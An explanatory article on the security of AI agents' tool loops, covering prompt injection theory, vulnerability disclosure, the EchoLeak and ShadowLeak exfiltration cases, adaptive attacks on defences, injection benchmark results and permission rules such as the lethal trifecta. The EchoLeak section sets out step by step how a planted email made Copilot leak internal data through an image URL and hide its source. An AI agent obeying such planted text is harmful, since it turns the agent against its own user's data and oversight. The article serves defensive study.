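# Security Risks of Unrestricted Perception-Action Loops in AI Agents, and How Agent Vulnerabilities Are Disclosed

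## What a perception-action loop is and how security flaws are recorded

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out through tools, such as a mail client, a web browser or a command line. The agent reads something, the model picks an action, the software performs it, and the result becomes the next thing the agent reads. Su, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, call this cycle the perception-action loop. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, prefers a plainer wording: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.)

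The loop that makes agents useful also makes them hard to secure. Anyone who can write something an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, can influence what the agent does next, and the agent acts with its user's accounts and permissions. People who find such a flaw in a product can report it through the software industry's existing system of private reports, public identifiers and severity scores, which was developed for bugs in ordinary code.

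### One agent, one task

Suppose a user asks an agent to go through the morning's email, file the invoices and draft a reply to anything urgent. The developer has given the agent tools for listing, reading, moving and drafting messages. The model can only produce text, so it acts on the mailbox by writing tool calls, which are structured requests that name an operation and its arguments. The surrounding software, called the runtime or harness, parses each request, runs it and returns the output to the model.

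| Step | New text in the context window | Model's decision | Tool call | Effect on the mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer's instructions, tool descriptions, user's request | Find out what has arrived | List unread messages | None |
| 2 | Senders and subject lines | Open the first message | Read message 1 | Message 1 now counts as read |
| 3 | Full text of message 1, an invoice | File it | Move message 1 to "Invoices" | Message 1 changes folder |
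| 4 | Confirmation of the move | Open the next message | Read message 2 | Message 2 now counts as read |
| Last | Confirmation of the last draft | Nothing left to do | None; the model writes a report to the user | None |

The context window is all the text the model receives at one step, though the term can also mean the maximum size of that text. By step 4, it contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and an email from someone who may be a stranger to both, all in one sequence.

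OpenAI's coding agent Codex follows the same pattern. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the software appends the output of each tool call to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, which saves time because OpenAI's servers can reuse earlier computation. As a result, whatever the agent read at step 3 is still in the prompt at step 30, unless the conversation has passed a set length and Codex has replaced it with a shorter equivalent.

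The user may see little of this. In the agents examined in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026), the settings and the messaging channel determine which parts of the transcript reach the user. Someone who reads "three invoices filed" may never see the calls the agent made before sending that message.

### The loop in symbols

Write $c_t$ for the context window at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action, $e_t$ for the state of the environment (here, the mailbox) and $o_t$ for the observation. One pass through the loop is then

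$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = T(e_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} = O(e_{t+1}, a_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = c_t \oplus a_t \oplus o_{t+1}.$$

The model $\pi$ samples ($\sim$) an action given the context, so the same context can yield different actions on different runs. The action changes the environment according to $T$. The tool returns an observation according to $O$, and the runtime appends ($\oplus$) the action and observation to the context. The loop ends when $a_t$ is a closing message instead of a tool call, or when $t$ reaches a maximum, if there is one.

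Unrolling the last equation gives $c_t = c_0 \oplus a_0 \oplus o_1 \oplus \dots \oplus a_{t-1} \oplus o_t$. Every observation is therefore an input to every later decision, so data that any tool returns can influence which tool the model picks afterwards. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) puts this first among the loop's security-relevant properties.

Pirch and colleagues give the same loop as pseudocode, but put it inside an outer loop that never ends. In the outer loop, the agent waits for an event (an incoming message, a notice from another service or a timer). A gateway checks who is allowed to send these events, but tool results bypass it and go straight onto the message list. A stranger whom the gateway would block can therefore still get text to the model by sending an email that the agent later opens.

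### What "unrestricted" means

The equations set no limits on the loop. The model may use everything in $c_t$, the action may be any call the tools accept, and $t$ may keep growing. A loop is unrestricted when nothing outside the model adds such limits, so no enforced rule controls which inputs may influence which actions, and no independent check happens before an action takes effect.

A limit on influence would prevent text from an unknown sender from affecting the email agent's calls to send or delete mail. Such limits are rare. Codex assigns each item in the prompt a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority), which Bolin describes as an indication of how much weight the content should have. But the model sets the actual weight, and no barrier stops it from setting it wrongly. When it treats instructions planted in an email as if the user had given them,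 the result is indirect prompt injection.

Limits on an agent's actions determine which tools it can use, with which arguments, and how far their effects can reach. These limits can differ within a single product. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses a command can reach. Tools that the user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, run outside that sandbox and have to provide their own guardrails.

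The remaining limit concerns when the loop stops or asks a person. Willison takes "to achieve a goal" to imply a stopping condition, and in a loose sense every agent has one, since the model eventually signals that it is finished. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why that is too weak, using code found in Bisheng, an open-source project. The code calls the model again for as long as its reply ends in a request for a web search, adding to the message history each time. The loop ends if the model stops requesting searches, but incoming text can influence whether it does, and the code sets no maximum number of calls and no timeout. A firm bound, such as a cap on turns or retries, a time limit or a budget, is one that the software enforces regardless of what the model writes.

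Hou and colleagues built a tool that searches source code for loops without such a bound and ran it on 6,549 agent repositories. It flagged 74 cases, and they confirmed 68 of them (91.9%) by hand, in 47 projects. Those projects make up under 1% of the repositories, but I would not read that as the true rate of the problem. The tool finds only failures that are visible in the structure of the code, and the 91.9% does not measure how many cases it missed. Popular frameworks already offer caps on turns or iterations, but developers leave them out, set them badly or put them outside the path that repeats.

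A limit on the number of turns does not prevent a harmful action on the second turn, so an agent's loop needs human approval as well as a stopping point. For example, requiring a person to approve each outgoing email adds an independent check before the email is sent.

In this definition, "enforced" excludes the security rules that developers often write into an agent's standing instructions, such as never forwarding passwords. Pirch and colleagues classify such rules as suggestion, not enforcement, because only the model applies them and later context can override them. An agent with no other controls therefore still runs an unrestricted loop, however many such rules it has.

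### Degrees of restriction

Most perception-action loops have some limits but not others. The same model could run email agents with very different limits. An agent that can only read and label messages may mislabel them under a stranger's influence, but it can do little worse. If it can also write drafts, a person still has to send them. If it can send email by itself, no person has to approve the message first. If it also has a command line, a single email may lead it to run programs on the user's computer.

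Real products vary in a similar way. Pirch and colleagues studied OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines with access to their files, command line and accounts, and related agents. They separate general-purpose agents such as OpenClaw from agents designed mainly for security (IronClaw), agents with deliberately little code (Nanobot) and wrappers that run an existing agent inside a locked-down environment (Nvidia's NemoClaw). These categories form only a rough ranking, since a small code base is easier to audit but isolates nothing by itself. When they tested these four products, several protections failed even against attackers of modest ability. All four agents mixed trusted and untrusted text in a single context. The makers seem to have worked hardest on limiting what the agents could do, without limiting what could influence them.

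Su and colleagues instead grade agents by autonomy. Scripted question-and-answer bots are at level 1 and voice assistants at level 2. Level 3, which includes tool-using systems such as AutoGPT, is the first with a closed loop, and level 5 is a hypothetical assistant with lasting goals of its own. An agent's autonomy is separate from how restricted it is, though the two are easy to confuse. A simple agent with an administrator's password can do great harm in three steps, while one that plans for hours on its own may be confined to a sandbox with no network access.

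### Where ordinary software differs

A conventional mail filter could do part of the same job. Its programmer writes a rule that moves a message to a folder if the subject line contains "invoice". The filter compares the text of an email with the rule, and nothing in that text can make it do something its code does not already allow. A reviewer can therefore read the source code and list everything an email could make the filter do.

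A reviewer can list an agent's tools but not what the agent will do with them. *Bounded Agents* (2026) distinguishes agents by their sequence of tool calls, which nobody fixes in advance and which emerges at run time from a context that includes untrusted data. Pirch and colleagues point out that even a "skill", a written procedure that users can add to an agent, may lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text. Dehghantanha's *SoK* (2026) therefore takes the viewpoint of classical security and treats the model as an untrusted code generator whose output needs validation before anything runs.

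Users want what an agent reads to have some influence on what it does, so blocking all such influence would not solve the problem. An urgent email, for example, should lead the agent to draft a reply. The difficulty is allowing the email to prompt that draft without letting it trigger any other action.

### How one ordinary bug entered the records

Programmers treat it as a defect when incoming data determines what code ordinary software runs. A severe case became public in December 2025 in React, a widely used library for building web pages. Part of React runs on the web server, where it translates browser requests into function calls. A flaw in how it decoded those requests let attackers run any code they chose on the server without logging in (React, 2025).

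A *weakness* is a general type of flaw, and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a numbered list of these types. The React bug is an example of CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data, which means rebuilding program objects from outside data without making sure the data is safe.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a particular product that somebody can exploit to break its security. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define it as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product" with a harmful effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability, and add that a vulnerability allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. An *exploit* is a working method of using the vulnerability, which here would be a web request built to trigger the faulty decoding.

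The CVE Program maintains the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability one identifier so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. The program allows organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to assign these identifiers within an agreed scope. The CNA is often the product's maker, as with Meta, which assigned CVE-2025-55182. CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, reproduces the record for that vulnerability in *CVE-2025-55182 (GCVE-0-2025-55182)* (2025). The record lists the three affected packages, their vulnerable versions, the weakness and a severity score.

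A GitHub advisory is a security notice published through GitHub, a site that hosts much open-source code. Its identifier begins with GHSA, and it may also have a CVE identifier. The React bug has both, and CIRCL's *ghsa-fv66-9v8q-g76r* (2025) lists the CVE identifier as an alias. GitHub staff check some advisories and match them to software packages, and projects that depend on those packages can then receive automatic alerts. GitHub imports other advisories from the US National Vulnerability Database without checking them, and these don't trigger alerts.

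The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. React's bug scored 10.0. An attacker could easily exploit it over the network without an account or any action by a user. The damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component, and the bug received the highest impact ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishing it on an agreed schedule. The CVE Program does not prescribe a particular policy for this. In React's case, researcher Lachlan Davidson reported the bug to Meta on 29 November, and Meta confirmed it the next day. By 1 December the React team had a fix and was working with hosting companies to protect sites before its release. On 3 December the team released the fix and the public notice together, but withheld further technical detail until the fix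 had reached users. Publication also informs attackers, and on 5 December the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the bug to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be exploited.

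## How text the agent reads can take over its decisions

React's developers could fix their bug because one identifiable piece of code controlled how the server decoded requests. An agent that obeys a stranger's email can't be fixed the same way, because no line of its code determines which sentences count as instructions. At every step, whether the language model treats a sentence as an instruction depends on the wording and position of everything in the context window.

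### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words encoded as numbers. At each step of the loop, the runtime turns the whole context window into a single sequence $x_1, \dots, x_k$. The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next,

$$P(x_{k+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_k).$$

The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until a tool call or message is complete. Tokens from the developer's instructions and from a stranger's email enter this calculation in the same way.

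Developers mark where text came from, as OpenAI does with the roles in Codex. But these markers are also tokens in the sequence, and they affect the model only because it was trained to respond to them. Developers train models to follow instructions from the system and the user and to disregard instructions inside tool results. This training can make a model very unlikely to obey a planted instruction, but it doesn't eliminate the possibility.

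An attacker can also imitate the cues the tendency depends on. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked StruQ, a defence that trains a model to keep instructions and data apart. Their automated attacker succeeded in every case they tried, mostly by writing text that resembled a system-level message. Newer models resist better, but they are still weaker against instructions that arrive inside other material. In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) reports OpenAI's own figures of 99.99% robustness to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect injection for a model released this autumn.

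### The comparison with SQL injection

Security engineers often explain prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. If a shop's website pastes search text straight into a query, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a product name may get the database to run it. The visitor could then read or change other customers' records.

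The analogy holds for the mistake developers make. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a parallel case in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve it. In both cases, a program joins trusted and untrusted text, then relies on the result as if the two were still separate.

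The comparison with SQL injection fails when developers look for a fix. Databases accept parameterised queries, in which the program sends the query with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately as the value for that blank. The database never interprets that value as SQL, so the protection covers even attacks that nobody has thought of yet. A prompt has no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. David C lists the substitutes (detecting injection attempts, training models to put instructions first, marking which text is data) and argues that they all try to impose this separation on a technology that doesn't make it. Prompt injection may therefore never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

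Unlike an SQL injection, which has to contain SQL, a planted instruction can be any sentence, even one the user would want the agent to obey. For example, someone who asks a coding agent to install a program "following the steps in its documentation" has told the agent to take instructions from a file that a stranger wrote.

David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, the security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its authority. Programmers can usually fix this flaw, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit what a confused model can do. The argument implies that resistance to attack can't be guaranteed, but a model with no internal boundary could still resist almost every attack that anyone tries. Only measurement can show how close current models come to that.

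### Who can write to what the agent reads

Nasr and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model to break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, a third party tries to turn the system against its user. In the indirect form, the attacker only needs access to something the agent will read, not to the agent itself.

| Reading channel | Who can write to it |
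|---|---|
| Web pages | The site's owner, and often anyone who can post a review or comment or buy an advert there |
| Email and calendar invitations | Anyone who has the address |
| Documents and attachments | Anyone with editing rights, and anyone who can send the user a file |
| Code repositories | Contributors and, in public projects, anyone who can open an issue or comment |
| Tool names and descriptions | The tool's developer, and whoever later controls its updates |
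| Logs and error messages | Anyone whose input the logged system records, such as a visitor filling in a form |
| Screenshots | Anyone who controls something visible on the screen |

Some of these channels are easy to overlook. A tool's description enters the context window before the agent begins its task, and users rarely read it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats malicious tool names and descriptions as a separate route of attack, called tool poisoning. A web server's log consists largely of what outsiders sent to the server, even though it looks like internal data. An agent investigating an error may be reading text that an attacker placed in the log by causing the error. If an agent saves notes for later sessions, text from any channel in the table can end up in its memory.

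The type of agent determines which channels matter most. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, web agents process arbitrary content from many sites, while coding agents work mainly with local files and development tools. Computer-use agents operate ordinary programs through their graphical interfaces, so an attacker can reach them through anything an application displays. Filtering the text of web pages does not protect an agent that reads pages as images.

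Outsiders can also mislead an agent with data that contains no instructions. Kim and colleagues call this malicious data injection, and their examples include a harmful software package and a false value for a financial parameter. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice that an attacker has forged. Better separation of instructions from data would not stop the payment, because the agent is following its user's instruction when it pays the account number on the invoice.

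### EchoLeak: an email that made Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailbox, files, internal sites and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported to Microsoft that an outsider could use Copilot to steal internal data by sending a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and its public identifier is CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the researchers' own account. Only employees could question Copilot, so an attacker could influence it only through text it might later read.

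The attacker's email was plain text, worded as a request to its human recipient, and never mentioned Copilot or AI. Microsoft screened incoming material with classifiers trained to catch prompt injections before they reached the model, but the classifiers missed this email. Ravia attributes the failure partly to a lack of realistic training examples, since an injection can be on almost any topic and in almost any tone or language.

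Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds passages related to each question and adds them to the context window, instead of loading the whole mailbox. The attacker therefore needed an email that would match questions the user hadn't asked yet. The researchers wrote a long email with sections on common workplace subjects, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the same instructions in each section. A search system that splits long messages into passages could then match the email to many questions.

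Later, an employee asked Copilot an ordinary question. The context window now held the question, internal documents and a passage from the attacker's email. The passage contained an instruction to put the most sensitive information in the context into a web address that pointed to the attacker's server, and the model followed it. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text from outside the organisation caused the model to use trusted data from inside it.

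Copilot could not send email on its own, so the attack sent the data out through Copilot's reply. A web address can carry data, which the server receives when a browser requests that address. The researchers first had Copilot include a link for the employee to click. Microsoft's software removed external links from replies, but it missed some less common link formats. The researchers then replaced the link with an image, because browsers load images without a click.

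The attacker still had to get around the Copilot page's content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser could load images. The attacker's server was not on it, but some Microsoft services that were would fetch an outside address on request. A SharePoint service worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, while a Teams service did not require this. The browser sent its request to Teams, which passed it on to the attacker with the stolen data inside. The attacker had also written in the email that its reader should never refer to it, so Copilot did not list it as a source.

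This attack was "zero-click" in the narrow sense that the employee did not have to open the email or click anything, but they did have to use Copilot. The attack could expose anything in the model's context, including the chat history and any documents Copilot had retrieved, but not the organisation's whole archive at once.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates Microsoft's first repairs to April 2025 and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It published the vulnerability's identifier on 11 June. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips the overlooked link notation and embedded images from incoming external content, and customers reportedly gained options to keep outside messages out of its context in some situations. Removing links and images blocks ways for data to leave. Keeping outside messages away from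 the model limits their influence but makes the assistant less useful, and neither change gives the model a boundary between instructions and data.

The flaw fits awkwardly into older categories. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists it under CWE-74, the general weakness for injection, whose full name refers to a failure to neutralise "special elements". In SQL injection, these include the quotation mark that ends a piece of text, but the email's instructions were ordinary English and contained no special elements for a filter to neutralise.

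Researchers had already shown that prompt injection worked against production systems before EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral therefore go too far when they call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" against such a system and write that these attacks were largely theoretical before it. Willison, in a short post on Aim's report, describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) includes one in Copilot itself. A researcher found in February 2024 that a phishing email could make Copilot search the inbox and hide the results in a link, and Microsoft fixed this in July. Unlike that attack, EchoLeak needed no click, and it got past several safeguards in a row. But it was also a demonstration by researchers, and Microsoft found no customers affected.

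A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing them. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might not have recorded it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

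### Defences against an attacker who adapts

A case like EchoLeak proves that an attack is possible but doesn't show how often such attacks work. Researchers estimate this using the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The rate depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. A static test replays a fixed list of known attacks, while in an adaptive test the attacker studies the defence, sees what fails and changes the attack.

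Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran adaptive tests on 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. The automated attacks all generated candidate texts, scored how close each came to success, and used the best to produce the next batch. One version used a language model to rewrite promising candidates, and another used reinforcement learning to train a model to write attacks. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

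| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text with special delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector flags suspicious text | Above 90% for each |
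| PIGuard | The same | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for matching tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated agent tasks, the fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. These defences resisted particular attacks but did not generalise. Many successful attack texts presented the harmful action as a routine step that the user's task required. Repeating the user's request does little to stop such a text, because it appears to support the request. It is also hard for detectors to flag, because nothing in it looks malicious out of context.

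The human contestants and the automated search both attacked the same subset of scenarios. The humans collectively succeeded in all of them, while the search succeeded in 69%.

These percentages come from attackers who had ample computing power and, when attacking detectors, could see the detector's confidence score after each try, so they don't represent the odds facing an ordinary user. The researchers tested whether each defence could fail and did not measure how much effort it took. They still recommend detectors as one layer of defence, because detectors stop crude attacks using few resources. But the study shows that a near-zero score on a fixed list is not evidence of security.

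### Results from 2026

Developers have since changed how they test. Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their latest models score so close to perfect on the common public tests that the scores no longer separate one model from the next. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained an automated attacker through self-play to find weaknesses that those tests miss.

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July. The table gives the model's results with extended thinking, a setting in which it reasons at length before acting.

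| Test | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Success against the model alone | Success with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan contest benchmark, 28 scenarios | Replays 1,130 attacks from human contestants | Up to 15 | 0.2% at one attempt, 2.0% within 15 | Not tested |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Adapts to earlier models, then attacks the new one | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
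| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Adapts directly to the test cases | 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario |
| Browser use, 129 scenarios | Professional red-teamers' attacks in prepared web environments | 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | 0% of attempts, no scenarios |

The improvement has been fast. Opus 4.8, the previous model in the series, failed on 31.5% of browser attempts and 7.03% of coding attempts under the same conditions. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, but it also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

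Models from different companies vary widely in how well they resist these attacks. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the most robust model from outside Anthropic. Anthropic published this comparison of its own models with competitors' models, but it built the benchmark with Gray Swan, the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and other developers. It also tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the competitors' public versions may have had some.

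The same model can resist injection attacks well in one setting and poorly in another. Claude Mythos 5 let through 0.45% of coding attacks and 29.7% of browser attacks. In February, VentureBeat reported a similar contrast for Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment but failed on the first attempt 17.8% of the time when it operated a graphical interface. A buyer can therefore learn little about a particular agent from its model's overall "injection rate".

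The best result, the zero in the browser test, has attracted the most attention. It came from Opus 5 running with auto mode, which restricts the loop by checking incoming tool results and blocking dangerous tool calls. The model alone still failed in 11 scenarios. The Decoder, a news site, took the zero to suggest that Opus 5 was nearly immune in Anthropic's own software, and contrasted it with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

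An agent that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, the true share of vulnerable situations could be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. This bound also assumes that future attackers resemble the ones in the test. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of auto mode in Anthropic's coding agent that found no successful attacks in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. A researcher's targeted attack later worked in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of tries. In November the security company PromptArmor reported successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, but its finding is consistent with the adaptive tests.

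### What repetition does to a small success rate

A low rate for one attempt can become a high rate for a persistent attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $n$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P_n = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p = 1\%$, the chance of at least one success in $n = 100$ attempts is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$. An even chance of success takes $\ln 0.5 / \ln(1-p)$ attempts, or roughly $0.69/p$. That is 69 attempts at a 1% success rate and 347 at 0.2%. Cutting the success rate to a fifth therefore means the attacker needs about five times as many attempts, which matters little if each attempt is an automated email but a great deal if each one risks discovery.

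Real attempts are not independent, so published results differ from the formula's predictions. The Decoder reported Gray Swan's results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5: 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at 100. Given the 4.7% rate, the formula predicts 38% at ten attempts and 99% at 100. The Opus 5 results differ even more from the formula's predictions.

| Opus 5 without safeguards | Success per attempt | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken, if attempts were independent | Scenarios actually broken |
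|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 200 | 27 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 9 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser use | 3.70% | 10 | 41 of 129 | 11 of 129 |

The computer-use row shows why. The attacker succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times. All of those successes came in one of the 14 scenarios, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time, so the average doesn't match the rate in any scenario.

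This holds in general. Let scenario $i$ have its own success rate $p_i$, and let $\bar{p}$ be the average. The function $1-(1-p)^n$ is concave for $n > 1$, meaning that it rises steeply at first and then flattens, so by Jensen's inequality

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right] \le 1-(1-\bar{p})^n.$$

Using an average rate in the formula therefore overstates the number of the $m$ scenarios in which an attack will succeed, unless all of them are equally vulnerable. But it greatly understates the danger to someone using an agent in the one weak scenario.

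Adaptation has the opposite effect, because the formula keeps $p$ fixed, while an attacker who learns from each failure raises it. A success rate measured by replaying old attacks is therefore a poor guide to the hundredth attempt by someone who has studied the first 99.

An attacker may also send one text to many people instead of many texts to one person. The expected number of successes is then $np$, so a 1% success rate and 10,000 recipients give 100 expected victims. This average is the same whether or not the attempts are independent, but dependence changes how the outcomes spread around it. For example, if all the recipients use the same product with the same settings, the text may work on a large share of them or on none.

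Defenders can try to stop an attacker before repeated attempts succeed. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. Anthropic considers its own tests generous to the attacker, since real attackers usually don't know the exact system they face and risk detection each time they try. These obstacles protect a custom-built agent better than a mass-market one, because anyone can subscribe to a widely sold assistant, practice on their own account until an attack works, and then send the victim a single email.

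## How tools and permissions turn a bad decision into damage

An email that fools the model causes damage only when the runtime carries out the tool calls the model writes in response. The amount of damage depends on what those tools can access.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The idea predates AI agents. In the textbook example, a compiler has permission to write to a billing file, where it records who used it. Its users don't have that permission, but they can choose the name of the compiler's output file. If a user enters the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrites it. The operating system allows this because it checks only the compiler's permission, not the user's.

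An email agent has the same problem as the compiler. It logs in with its user's credentials, so the mail server treats every request as the user's own. A stranger who can't search the mailbox can send an email that leads the agent to search it.

Programmers can fix the compiler by making it use a user's own permissions to open any file that user names. This works because the compiler receives the file name as a separate input and can identify who supplied it. A language model generates each tool call from everything in its context window, so the runtime can't determine from the call whether the user or a stranger's email prompted it.

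Suppose an email leads the agent to find the latest contract and send it to an outside address. The agent searches the mailbox, opens the contract and sends a message. The user is allowed to do all three, and on another day might ask the agent to make the same tool calls to send the contract to a lawyer.

A permission check that considers one call at a time can't separate these cases. Let $A(a) = 1$ if the user's account may make call $a$, and $0$ otherwise. The runtime allows a run of calls $a_0, \dots, a_n$ when

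$$A(a_0) = A(a_1) = \dots = A(a_n) = 1.$$

Let $r$ be the call that reads the contract and $s$ the call that sends it. If the user sometimes needs each of them, then $A(r) = A(s) = 1$, and the run $(r, s)$ passes too. To block the theft, the check has to forbid $r$ or $s$, which removes a tool that legitimate tasks need. Checking the whole run helps only partly, because the theft and the errand for the lawyer may consist of identical steps. The check would also need information about what prompted the agent to send the contract.

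### Two rules about combinations of powers

Developers can limit which capabilities an agent has at the same time instead of judging each run. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent follows them by sending the private data out. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this theft.

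Meta proposed a broader rule four months later. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) opens with an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which reads new messages from various senders, looks through the existing inbox and sends replies. The rule, as Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reprints it, applies until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. Until then, an agent must have no more than two of these properties within a session:

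- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

To "change state" means to alter something outside the conversation, for example by deleting a file or making a payment. Any agent with Willison's three powers also has Meta's three properties, so an agent that obeys the Rule of Two can't have the lethal trifecta. But an agent can break Meta's rule without having the trifecta, for example if it reads customers' complaints and can delete their records but can't contact anyone outside the company.

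Email-Bot has all three properties. The table shows what happens when a developer takes away one of its powers at a time.

| Version of the email agent | Has the lethal trifecta? | Obeys the Rule of Two? | What an attacker may still achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all mail, searches the mailbox, sends replies | Yes | No | Theft of private mail |
| Reads mail from approved colleagues only | No | Yes | Theft of private mail, through a colleague's hijacked account |
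| Works in a separate mailbox with nothing private in it | No | Yes | Fraudulent messages from the company's address |
| Can't send, but can move and delete messages | No, if every other exit is closed | No | Loss or concealment of messages |
| Can only read messages and summarise them for the user | No, if every other exit is closed | Yes | A false summary that the user acts on |

The second version depends on what counts as untrusted. If an approved colleague forwards a stranger's message, the stranger's text reaches the model under a trusted name. This version is also much less useful, because sorting mail from strangers is a large part of the job.

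Removing private data prevents its theft, but the agent can still send messages on the company's behalf. An outsider could get it to tell customers, falsely, that the company's bank details have changed. The diagram in Conffab's copy labels every pair of properties "Safe", which overstates the safety of an agent that strangers can influence and that writes to other people.

The rules differ on the fourth version. The agent can't send data out, so the trifecta is incomplete, but the agent can still change state by deleting an invoice or hiding a security warning. The developer also has to find every way data can leave. In EchoLeak, Copilot couldn't send email, but the data leaked through the URL of an image.

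An agent that can't change anything satisfies both rules, but an attacker can still try to make it report that a supplier has a new account number, and the user may then send a payment there. This doesn't refute Meta's rule, which aims only to avoid the "highest impact consequences" of prompt injection, though it would be hard to argue that a large enough payment isn't one of them. The rule also doesn't protect a company that runs two agents if each follows it on its own but one passes strangers' text to the other.

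### Semantic Kernel: a search tool that could run programs

Both rules assume that developers know what their tools can do. In May, Microsoft (2026) described two flaws in Semantic Kernel that made this assumption false. Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents. It offers tools to a model and runs the calls the model writes. Through either flaw, injected text could cause code to run on the host, the computer where the agent runs.

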